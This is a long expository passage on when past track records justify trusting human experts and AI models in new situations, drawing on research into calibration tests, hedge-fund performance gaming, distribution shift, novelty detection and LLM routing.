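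Larger models and more varied training data seem to reduce the problem. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had less influence, but still some, on how evenly the model served different groups of speakers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger language models trained from different seeds become more alike late in training, while smaller ones never do. The models converged faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones, so they agree least where training data are scarce.

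A stress test may help a listener choose the best copy for some tasks but not others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often one can prove that small changes to an image won't alter a model's answer. For models that read handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one set of images also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For models that look for frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

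Models from different developers can also score similarly but make different errors. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models that each scored above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. To show why this matters, they simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which an AI system reads the patients' records. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the study's scale.

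| Simulated reader | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two readers with nearly equal records lead to opposite errors about the drug, and the reader with the worst record gives the estimate closest to the truth. Yang and Wang then had eight real language models grade essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' grades, compared with 0.44 with human grades.

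### Passing a test without knowing anything

The models in those experiments had all learned something about their subject, but an advisor can also build a respectable record without knowing anything about it.

Suppose wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, because it rains on half the days. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 0% and 100% is also calibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, use examples like this to introduce a more general result, which they first published in 1998. A forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology can achieve calibration in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, even one chosen by an opponent who sees all the earlier forecasts.

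The forecaster has to randomize. An opponent who could predict every forecast would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and the forecasts would then be badly wrong. To prove that randomizing is enough, Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster loses whatever the opponent gains:

1. The forecaster may state only multiples of 1/k, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on when k is 10.
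2. Suppose the opponent had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any dice it would roll. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and state the nearest multiple. Over a long enough run, the expected miscalibration would be at most 1/k.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who may randomize can do as well without the announcement as with it. So some randomized rule keeps miscalibration that low against every possible sequence.

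The rule uses only past forecasts and outcomes. It makes the forecasts fit the outcomes over a long run, but it doesn't guarantee that the next day's forecast will be accurate.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to a very wide class of tests. His theorem assumes that the test is decided after a fixed number of forecasts, and that an expert who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass, whatever those probabilities were. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the test. Under these conditions, a forecaster who knows nothing else can pass with the same high probability, however the outcomes turn out. Foster and Vohra add that keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

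Suppose a test consists of one forecast, the chance of rain tomorrow, and has to pass a truly informed expert at least 95% of the time. If it failed everyone who said 50% before a wet day, it would fail an expert half the time when the true chance of rain was 50%. The same would happen if it failed them before a dry day, so the test can't do either, and anyone can pass by saying 50%. With more questions the forecaster needs a more complicated strategy, but Sandroni proved that one always exists.

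Some tests avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its assumptions. The test in Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) requires the expert to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible history, including those that never happen. However an ignorant expert randomizes among theories, there are sequences of outcomes on which the expert is certain to fail. But if the outcomes come from one of a finite list of processes, an ignorant expert who has the list can still make failure very unlikely, whichever process is the true one. Foster and Vohra note that a related test can take an extremely long time to catch an ignorant forecaster.

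Another way out is to assume something about the world, such as that the order of outcomes carries no information. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a test that ignorant experts can't game if that assumption holds. The assumption would be unsafe for someone worried about a change of regime, where order matters a great deal. Foster and Vohra also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which researchers think is probably impossible on ordinary computers. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the verdict with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. When experts can gather more information after signing, such a contract can attract informed experts and deter charlatans.

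The most practical solution is to compare advisors. Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 20% on the same hundred days. They can't both be calibrated on those days, and we can tell from the outcomes which is closer. Foster and Vohra report that Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart built a test on this idea, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group made. It works well if one member of the group knows the true probabilities. But Olszewski and Sandroni have shown that if nobody knows them, forecasters can still pass a test designed to identify the one who does.

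These theorems therefore give much more reason to discount an advisor's good calibration than a record of beating others on the same questions. In the alternating-weather example, the forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and the one who knows the pattern scores 0. The Good Judgment Project compared its forecasters with one another on the same questions, so calibration alone would not have made anyone a superforecaster.

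### Ten clean years

Comparing scores helps little when two advisors would differ only in an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose one investment fund is safe and another has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The safe fund is certain to have ten clean years, and the risky one has them with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Ten clean years therefore favor the safe fund by only about 1.2 to 1. An investor who first thought a fund equally likely to be safe or risky should now put the chance that it is safe at about 55%. It would take about 148 clean years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

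Fund managers can create this kind of record on purpose. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager called Oz who raises $100 million. He sells about 111 contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, happens during the year. The buyers pay a fair price of $100,000 per contract, which brings the fund to about $111 million. Oz puts it all in government bonds that yield 4%.

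In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. Investors see a return of 15.5%, although the bonds paid only 4%. When the event does happen, Oz has to pay out $111 million, and almost nothing is left. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and in that case nobody finds out what he was doing. With the usual fees, Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million over the five years, although he has no skill.

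Foster and Young prove that this works for any record of beating a benchmark, such as government bonds. If a skilled manager's fund grows by a factor of x relative to the benchmark in a year, an unskilled manager can match that growth with probability 1/x and lose everything otherwise. These probabilities multiply over several years, so an unskilled manager can imitate ten years of beating the benchmark by 4% with probability 1/1.04¹⁰, or about 68%. The fund with a 2% risk of collapse could use the same trick to beat its benchmark by about 2% in every year it doesn't collapse, so it might well look better than the safe fund.

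The proof assumes that managers can sell such contracts at a fair price and face no penalty for bad results. Investors who see only the returns can't detect the strategy, though seeing the fund's holdings would help. In the later version of the paper, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) argue that postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses would not solve the problem. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts. In their model, managers also take hidden risks to look skilled, but a long-term contract can deter them if the payment dates depend on the manager's results so far.

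Few real hedge funds are as crude as Oz's, but many do seem to earn part of their returns by accepting rare losses. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) reports that funds that lost value when the risk of a crash was high earned over 6% a year more on average than funds protected against it. The funds that did worst in the 1998 crisis also did predictably worse than others in 2007–2008. One bad year can therefore reveal more about a fund's risk than a calm decade, because safe and risky funds get clearly different results only in bad years.

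### Whoever predicted the last crisis

Calm years reveal little about advisors, but having predicted the last crisis may not be a good reason to trust one either. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. They examined professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys and ran two laboratory experiments. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six of them, was the least accurate overall. His forecasts missed the outcomes by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

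One of Denrell's examples is the economist Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the most accurate in the last survey of the period. Sohn had expected high inflation when most analysts expected it to be low, and he attributed his forecast to a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who considers all the evidence seldom has reason to predict one. Forecasters who overreact to a single sign predict them often, and are sometimes right. Suppose a crisis comes in one year out of twenty. Careful forecasters raise the alarm before 20% of crises and in 1% of calm years, while reckless ones raise it in half of all years at random. If the two groups are the same size, someone who correctly predicted a crisis is 2.5 times as likely to be reckless as careful. Yet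 the chance of a crisis is about 50% when a careful forecaster next raises the alarm, and only 5%, the average for all years, when a reckless one does.

The result depends on how well careful forecasters can predict a crisis. If they warned of 80% of crises, a correct prediction would count slightly in favor of the forecaster. Denrell goes further when he says that successful bold predictions are no sign of competence at all. His evidence for professional forecasters is also fairly narrow. The blog Daily Speculations points out that the survey data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, a short period without a major financial crisis.

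Even so, one correct prediction is a poor reason to defer to someone about the next crisis. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that we may end up giving awards to "a procession of cranks". In the invented example, the full twenty-year record would easily separate the two types of forecaster, because a reckless one raises nine or ten false alarms while a careful one usually raises none. Looking only at the crisis year hides those false alarms, just as grading weather models only on extreme days hides theirs.

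A listener should therefore ask for all of a forecaster's past predictions, including those for years when nothing happened. It also helps to know why the forecaster expected the crisis. Someone who foresaw a banking collapse after studying risky mortgages may well be worth consulting about mortgages again, but that success is little reason to trust them about a crisis that starts with a cyberattack.

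## Checking whether a record covers the question

A complete record, false alarms included, may still come from the wrong kind of question. A listener can check how much of it applies in four steps:

1. Ask what has changed since the advisor earned the record: the mix of questions, or the relation between the evidence and the outcome.
2. If only the mix has changed, give more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones, and work out how much evidence is left.
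3. If the relation may have changed, look for reasons outside the record to think it still holds.
4. Watch for warning signs, such as disagreement among advisors with equally good records.

### A new mix or a new relation

Suppose a hospital has tested an AI system that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The system diagnosed 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, and 980 of the 1,000 were adults and 20 were children. A clinic where about two-thirds of the patients are children now wants to use it. If the same X-ray from a patient of the same age is as likely to mean pneumonia at the clinic as at the hospital, only the mix of patients has changed, which researchers call *covariate shift*.

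Now suppose a new virus starts leaving the same marks on the lungs as pneumonia. The X-rays look the same as before, but the marks are now weaker evidence of pneumonia. In *Lecture 2* of a course at Columbia University, Tian (2024) calls this *posterior drift* and gives an error bound with a separate term for each kind of change.

The 42°C day changes the mix of questions, while the central bank's new target changes the relation between questions and answers. A listener can detect a new mix by comparing new questions with old ones, before knowing any answers. Detecting a new relation requires outcomes or other knowledge about the world, such as a medical report about the virus.

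### Reweighting past questions

If only the mix has changed, the clinic can correct for it by weighting each past patient by the share of such patients in the new mix divided by their share in the old one. Children go from 2% of patients to about 67%, so each child in the record gets a weight of about 34. Adults go from 98% to about 33%, so each adult gets a weight of about a third. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the clinic can use 1 for each child and 0.01 for each adult.

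The reweighted success rate is the total weight of the patients the system got right, divided by the total weight of all the patients. It depends heavily on a few cases, because the 20 children now have two-thirds of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures how much evidence is left:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

*Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. If each answer has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n answers has variance σ²/n. The effective sample size is the n that makes the two variances equal.

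For the clinic, Σw is 20 × 1 + 980 × 0.01 = 29.8, and Σw² is 20 × 1² + 980 × 0.01² = 20.098. The effective sample size is therefore 29.8² / 20.098, or about 44. If the system was right about 80% of the children and 80% of the adults, the clinic's estimate is still 80%, but the margin of error is much wider.

| Which patients count | Effective sample size | 95% margin on an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
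| All 1,000 equally | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| Reweighted for the clinic | 44 | ±12 points |
| Only the 20 children | 20 | ±18 points |

The last row is the relevant one for a doctor diagnosing a single child. Reweighting can also change the estimate itself. If the system had been right about only 12 of the 20 children, its overall record would still be almost 80%, but the estimate for the clinic would fall to 67%.

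Reweighting seems to cause instability mostly by reducing the effective sample size. *JAWS* (2022) examined a method that gives a range for each prediction, and measured how often the true values fell inside the ranges. This share varied more between trials under covariate shift. It varied by almost the same amount when there was no shift but the sample was only as large as the effective sample size under shift.

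In practice, the groups are usually less obvious than adults and children. One solution is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then give the most weight to the old cases that look most like new ones. This requires a batch of new cases. If there is only one new question, the weights are just the listener's own judgments of how closely each old case resembles it.

The listener also has to decide which features matter. Suppose the clinic wants past cases that match its patients in age, type of scanner, main symptom and season. If each feature after age rules out half of the remaining cases, only two or three of the 20 children are left. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may fail when the effective sample size is small, and recommends selecting fewer features before reweighting. That helps only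 if the discarded features don't affect the advisor's accuracy, which is hard to know for an unfamiliar kind of question.

Reweighting cannot help if no past question resembles the new one. If all 1,000 patients in the record had been adults, no weights could make them evidence about children. The formula would not reveal the problem, because every adult would get the same weight and the effective sample size would be 1,000. *P3O* (2019) therefore requires that anything that can occur in the new mix must also have been possible in the old one, and the listener has to check this before using the measure.

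### A bound on the error in a new regime

The best-known theory of how errors carry over covers both kinds of change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider questions with two possible answers and a family of rules for answering them. An advisor follows one of those rules, and its error is the share of questions it gets wrong. Apart from a term for sampling error, they prove that

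error in the new regime ≤ error in the old regime + d/2 + λ

The distance term, d/2, measures how different the new questions look from the old ones. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules in the family, between how often the two rules disagree on the old questions and how often they disagree on the new ones. The last term, λ (lambda), is the total error of the best joint rule, which is the rule in the family with the lowest sum of old error and new error.

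The proof is short:

1. An advisor's new error is at most its rate of disagreement with the best joint rule on new questions, plus that rule's own new error.
2. The rate of disagreement on new questions is at most the rate on old questions plus d/2.
3. The rate of disagreement on old questions is at most the advisor's old error plus the joint rule's old error.

Adding these up gives the bound, since the joint rule's two errors sum to λ. For example, if the X-ray system had an old error of 20%, a distance term of 10% and a λ of 5%, its error at the clinic would be at most 35%.

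We can estimate the distance term without knowing any new outcomes by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. The easier they are to tell apart, the greater the distance. But λ includes the joint rule's error on new questions, so estimating it requires new outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if we had enough new outcomes to estimate λ accurately, we would not need to rely on the old record.

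The central bank is an extreme case. Suppose a phrase that used to come before an interest-rate cut now comes before a rise, and vice versa. The statements look the same, so the distance term is zero. But any rule that used to be right is now wrong, and each rule's old and new error rates add up to 100%. λ is therefore 1, and the bound allows an analyst with a perfect record to be wrong every time.

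The theory was more informative in an experiment on Amazon reviews. Ben-David and colleagues trained programs to tell positive reviews from negative ones for one type of product, such as books, and tested them on clothing reviews. They assumed that λ was small because words of praise mean much the same for any product. The bound was far too loose to predict the actual error, and for books and DVDs the distance term alone was above one half. Still, programs trained on product types further from clothing by this measure made more errors.

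They also show that old data can become worse than useless. With values close to those in their experiment, once about 3,130 new reviews have known answers, the bound is lowest when the old data is ignored entirely, however many old reviews are available. More old data reduces random error but doesn't correct for the difference between the products.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even a cleverer method could not avoid these limits without further assumptions. In one of its examples, questions are points on a line. The old questions are at odd-numbered positions, where the answer is always no, and the new ones are at even-numbered positions, where it is always yes. Each rule in the family splits the line at one point, with yes on the left and no on the right. No question's answer has changed, so this counts as covariate shift,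 and the two sets of points are so closely interleaved that the distance between them is almost zero. Yet a rule with a perfect record on the old questions gets nearly all the new ones wrong.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the relationship between cases and outcomes does not. It proves that, without outcomes from the new situation, no method can guarantee success if the only further assumption is that the new mix of cases is close to the old one, or that a single rule predicts well in both situations. The paper also constructs pairs of problems that look the same in the available data, where reweighting the old cases to match the new mix greatly improves the answers to one problem and makes the answers to the other much worse.

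### How often good records transfer

The theorems describe the worst case, and in practice good records often carry over to new situations. The best-known evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, mostly for classifying images, and scored each one on images like those in its training data and on images from a new source. When they rescaled the two scores and plotted one against the other, the points often fell close to a straight line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in new-source scores that the line accounts for.

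| Old images | New images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs | A later set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A later set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, with models trained first on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, with models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 |

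Most models did worse on the new images than their old scores suggested. But their ranking barely changed in the first three rows, and a listener needs only the ranking to choose the best advisor.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples from several hospitals used to test how well models detect signs of breast cancer. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Like the underspecified models in the previous section, these models had equal records but behaved differently.

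Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on Camelyon17 the models that did better at the old hospitals sometimes did worse at the new one. They retrained the last layer of each of ten trained networks many times, for different lengths of time and with different random seeds. Some of the retraining used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital often rose with accuracy at the old ones up to a point and then fell. They also found inverse relations, to different degrees, in four of five other datasets.

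Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse relation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only models with the same amount of training and put all ten networks on one graph. The models then seemed to have the same accuracy on old data and widely varying accuracy on new data.

Such reversals can happen when a model learns a cue that works under the old conditions but misleads under the new ones. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from data in which most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand, and so labels any animal on grass as a cow. Relying more on the background improves its score on similar data but makes it more likely to mislabel a camel on grass.

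Two papers from 2025 argue that accuracy on the line results partly from how researchers build their tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests of new conditions leave out the changes that would make misleading cues harmful. For example, new photographs in which cows are still on grass can't show that a model relies on grass to recognize cows.

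The other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows that averaging can hide failures. The researchers searched widely used test sets and found groups of similar examples on which the pattern breaks down. Similarly, the good overall score of the weather office's AI model hid its poor results on the ten record days.

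Wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can also reverse the pattern, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. In their experiment with satellite images, models with better old scores had better new scores when the labels were clean, but worse ones when many labels were wrong. The reversal disappeared if training stopped before the models had memorized the wrong labels. Models that had memorized more of the wrong labels would therefore have better records on the same flawed data.

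Recent work on language models suggests that rankings transfer well when the task stays the same. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting, by how well they identified the subjects of texts. The rankings on two real collections correlated at 0.958. Rankings on a synthetic collection also agreed with both, though less closely.

When the task changes, the evidence is more mixed. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) finds high correlations between most of ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. But it also reports that scores on the coding test HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings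 on tests of common sense with rankings on tasks that should require it. Models typically moved by six or seven places, and the top three on a test were seldom the top three on a task.

These results are compatible. If a group includes very weak and very strong models, the strong ones will probably do better at almost everything, which is enough to produce a high correlation. But a listener usually chooses among the strongest few, which differ less and whose order can easily change with the task. *Item Response Scaling Laws* recommends checking that two tests rank models similarly before using a score from one to predict performance on the other, unless the tests were clearly designed to measure the same thing.

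### When to trust an expert's intuition

Human experts seldom have scores on two large sets of questions, so a listener may have to judge the conditions in which they learned. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to agree on how to do this. Kahneman had mostly studied errors of intuition, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), conclude that intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

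1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next.
2. The expert has had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognize infants who were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who interviewed them identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein think the first condition fails for predicting the price of a single share or political events many years ahead, so experience in those fields produces confidence without much skill.

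Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Anyone who looked only at his excellent record would have trusted him.

The conditions have to hold for the particular question, because experts are often skilled at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The second condition, a chance to learn the environment's patterns, can fail even when the environment is regular. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Such a building may show reliable signs that it is about to collapse,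 but few firefighters have had a chance to learn them.

A listener can often check both conditions before the outcome is known, so they are useful for new questions. But they apply to skilled intuition, and an expert may instead reason from a well-tested theory, as an engineer might about the skyscraper's steel. For statistical advisors, Kahneman and Klein list different conditions, including a body of similar past cases and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the method obsolete.

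An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. People feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is weak or repetitive. But Kahneman and Klein count noticing that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, as when a doctor realizes that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. An expert who says "I haven't seen this before" is therefore giving useful information.

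### Warning signs and how they fail

When advisors with equally good records disagree about a new question, at least one of them must be wrong. If two advisors give different answers to 30% of the new questions, at most one of them is right each time, so their average error rate on the new questions must be at least 15%. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing any outcomes.

The true error can be much higher than disagreement implies, because advisors can agree on a wrong answer. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of image classifiers disagreed on 51% of the photographs of objects in unusual settings. That implies an average error of at least 25.5%, but the actual error was 74%. Disagreement is more useful for comparing accuracy than for estimating it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested whether agreement among models predicts their accuracy on unfamiliar images. The rank correlation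 between agreement and actual accuracy was 0.926 on one collection and 0.979 on another, although the models' stated confidence was badly calibrated on both.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Models trained on the same pictures of cows and camels will probably all make the same mistake about a camel in a meadow. Teney and colleagues note that even networks with very different designs often fail in similar ways.

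*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes between a model declining to answer because a familiar case could go either way (*ambiguity rejection*) and declining because the case is too unlike its training data (*novelty rejection*). The paper mentions the kind of medical system the clinic needs, one that declines to make predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on.

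One type of novelty detector estimates how common each sort of input was in the training data and rejects inputs that would have been very rare. Another is trained only on familiar examples to compress each input and then rebuild it. If the rebuilt version is poor, the input is probably unfamiliar.

Choosing the advisor with the best record doesn't ensure that they will recognize an unfamiliar situation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers. Up to about 76% accuracy on ordinary images, more accurate classifiers were also better at recognizing unfamiliar images. Above that level, more accurate classifiers were very slightly worse at it.

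Detectors can also raise false alarms. A 42°C day is unfamiliar to both of the weather office's models, but that alone doesn't make the physics-based forecast unreliable. It is more dangerous for a detector to miss an unfamiliar case. The camel in the meadow consists of familiar parts, and the grass may make the model very confident that the animal is a cow. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that many detectors fail in such cases because they rely on low confidence as a warning sign, and a strong misleading cue keeps the model's confidence high.

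**The advisor's own uncertainty.** In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal activity before it produced a word to try to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. A simple predictor trained on trivia questions also worked on several unfamiliar sets of knowledge questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence.

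Other measures of confidence are less reliable on new material. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model during training. Perplexity measures how little probability a model gives to the correct output, so lower is better. On familiar data, perplexity fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities. The model had grown more confident during training, including about its mistakes.

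If many kinds of failure appeared only once in a test, there are probably other kinds that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, from 1953, gives the chance that the next run will produce a new kind. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 test runs, that chance is about 1.2%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for deciding when to stop testing. The method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the limit remains valid even if the developer checks it after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough. The method assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same after release or changes in a way the developer knows, so it can't limit the chance of failures caused by an unforeseen change.

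Most of these checks would miss the new virus. The X-rays look ordinary, so a novelty detector has nothing to flag, and several systems trained before the virus appeared would probably give the same wrong diagnosis. The clinic would have to learn about the virus from elsewhere or collect some outcomes of its own, for example by giving every tenth patient a laboratory test. A large change in the error rate can show up quickly. If the rate were still 20%, the chance of the system misdiagnosing six or more of the first ten tested patients would be less than 1%.

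## Routing questions among AI models when the task is new

Many companies use several AI models and let a program called a router decide which one answers each query. The router chooses before any model has answered, based on the models' scores on earlier queries, so it automates the practice of choosing an advisor by track record. To measure how well this works, researchers run every model on thousands of questions, hide one kind of question from the router while it learns, and then compare its choices on those questions with the alternatives.

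### How a router chooses

A typical router works in four steps:

1. Its developers run every available model on a large set of past queries. They record each model's *reward*, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the cost of the answer in dollars.
2. An encoder turns every query into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. For a new query, the router uses the recorded results to estimate each model's reward and cost.
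4. It sends the query to the model with the highest estimated utility:

utility = reward − penalty × cost

The company sets the penalty on cost. At 0, only accuracy counts. At 10, an extra ten cents cancels out one correct answer, and at 500, an extra fifth of a cent does.

The simplest way to carry out the third step is nearest-neighbour routing. The router finds the past queries whose embeddings are closest to the new one and averages each model's results on them. Suppose a company has two models, Large and Small, and a customer asks how long a 240-litre tank takes to drain at 8 litres a minute. These are the five nearest past queries:

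| Past query | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a pump to fill a pool | right | right |
| Distance between two trains | right | right |
| Paint needed for a fence | right | wrong |
| Interest on a loan | right | right |
| Ages of three siblings | wrong | wrong |
| Estimated reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average cost | $0.010 | $0.001 |

With no penalty, Large's estimated utility is 0.8 and Small's is 0.6. At a penalty of 10, Large's is 0.8 − 10 × 0.010 = 0.70 and Small's is 0.59. At 50, they are 0.30 and 0.55, so the router chooses Small. The router switches from Large to Small at a penalty of about 22.

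Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this rule with 100 neighbours in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, a study led by researchers at MIT. They used two public collections of model results, taking 34,771 queries covering 11 models from RouterBench and 43,887 queries covering 13 models from SPROUT. Each collection combines several older tests, which the researchers call task families. RouterBench has seven, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). SPROUT has six. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison between routing rules is still informative.

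On familiar families, the neighbour rule had an average utility of 0.728 on RouterBench across 13 penalties, compared with 0.699 for always using the best single model. But 95.5% of a query's neighbours came from its own family, and a rule that looked up the best model for each family scored 0.721. The router was mostly recognizing the type of task and choosing the model that had done best on it. Nearly all the benefit on RouterBench came from spending less, since accuracy was almost unchanged. With the penalty at 0, the router scored 0.7925 and the best single model 0.7922. On SPROUT, accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points.

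### When a whole family is missing

The researchers then hid one family at a time, trained the router on the others and tested it on the hidden one. A single other family now supplied most of a query's 100 neighbours, 78.4% on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT.

Torti and colleagues tested whether the family with the most neighbours was a good guide by using each remaining family separately to predict how the models would compare on the hidden one. On RouterBench, the family with the most neighbours was the best predictor in only 7 of the 91 combinations of hidden family and penalty, while picking a family at random would have succeeded about 15 times. On SPROUT, it was the best predictor in 21 of 78 combinations, against about 16 for random picks. Results at similar penalties tend to agree, so these counts are weaker evidence than they look, but they give little reason to think that closeness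 in meaning identifies the best predictor.

The neighbour rule scored 0.6615 on RouterBench and 0.7529 on SPROUT. Always using the best single model scored slightly higher, at 0.6618 and 0.7575. The researchers chose that model from the remaining families only, so a company could have made the same choice without any results on the hidden task. The neighbours' results also predicted reward less accurately than each model's average over all the training queries, with a squared error of 0.206 against 0.190 on RouterBench and 0.207 against 0.192 on SPROUT.

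One reason is that two queries can share a subject but need very different kinds of answer. Suppose the company's records contain no worked problems, and the queries nearest to the one about the tank are multiple-choice maths questions. The models answer those with a single letter, at a tenth of the cost of a full solution. If the success rates are the same as before and the penalty is 50, the router estimates a utility of 0.75 for Large and about 0.60 for Small, so it chooses Large. But Large writes out a full solution for $0.010, which gives an average utility of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for Small.

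Something like this probably happened with GSM8K. Its problems call for worked answers, but when the researchers hid that family of questions, most of the neighbours were multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

### Two repairs

The first repair, Family Adaptation, keeps the embeddings and changes the rule. A classifier learns to tell the familiar families apart and gives the probability that a new query belongs to each. For each model, the router multiplies its average utility in each family by that family's probability and adds the results. For example, the classifier might give the tank query a 50% chance of being a programming task, 30% of being multiple choice and 20% of being conversation. If Small's average utilities in those families are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its estimated utility on the query is 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.57.

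Family Adaptation is a coarse form of reweighting by resemblance that weights whole families instead of single queries. It uses no new facts about the query, but it draws on broad averages from several families, while the neighbour rule relies on a hundred results that mostly come from one. The classifier's training also gives every family equal weight, so a small family can still have some influence. It scored 0.7006 on RouterBench and 0.7603 on SPROUT.

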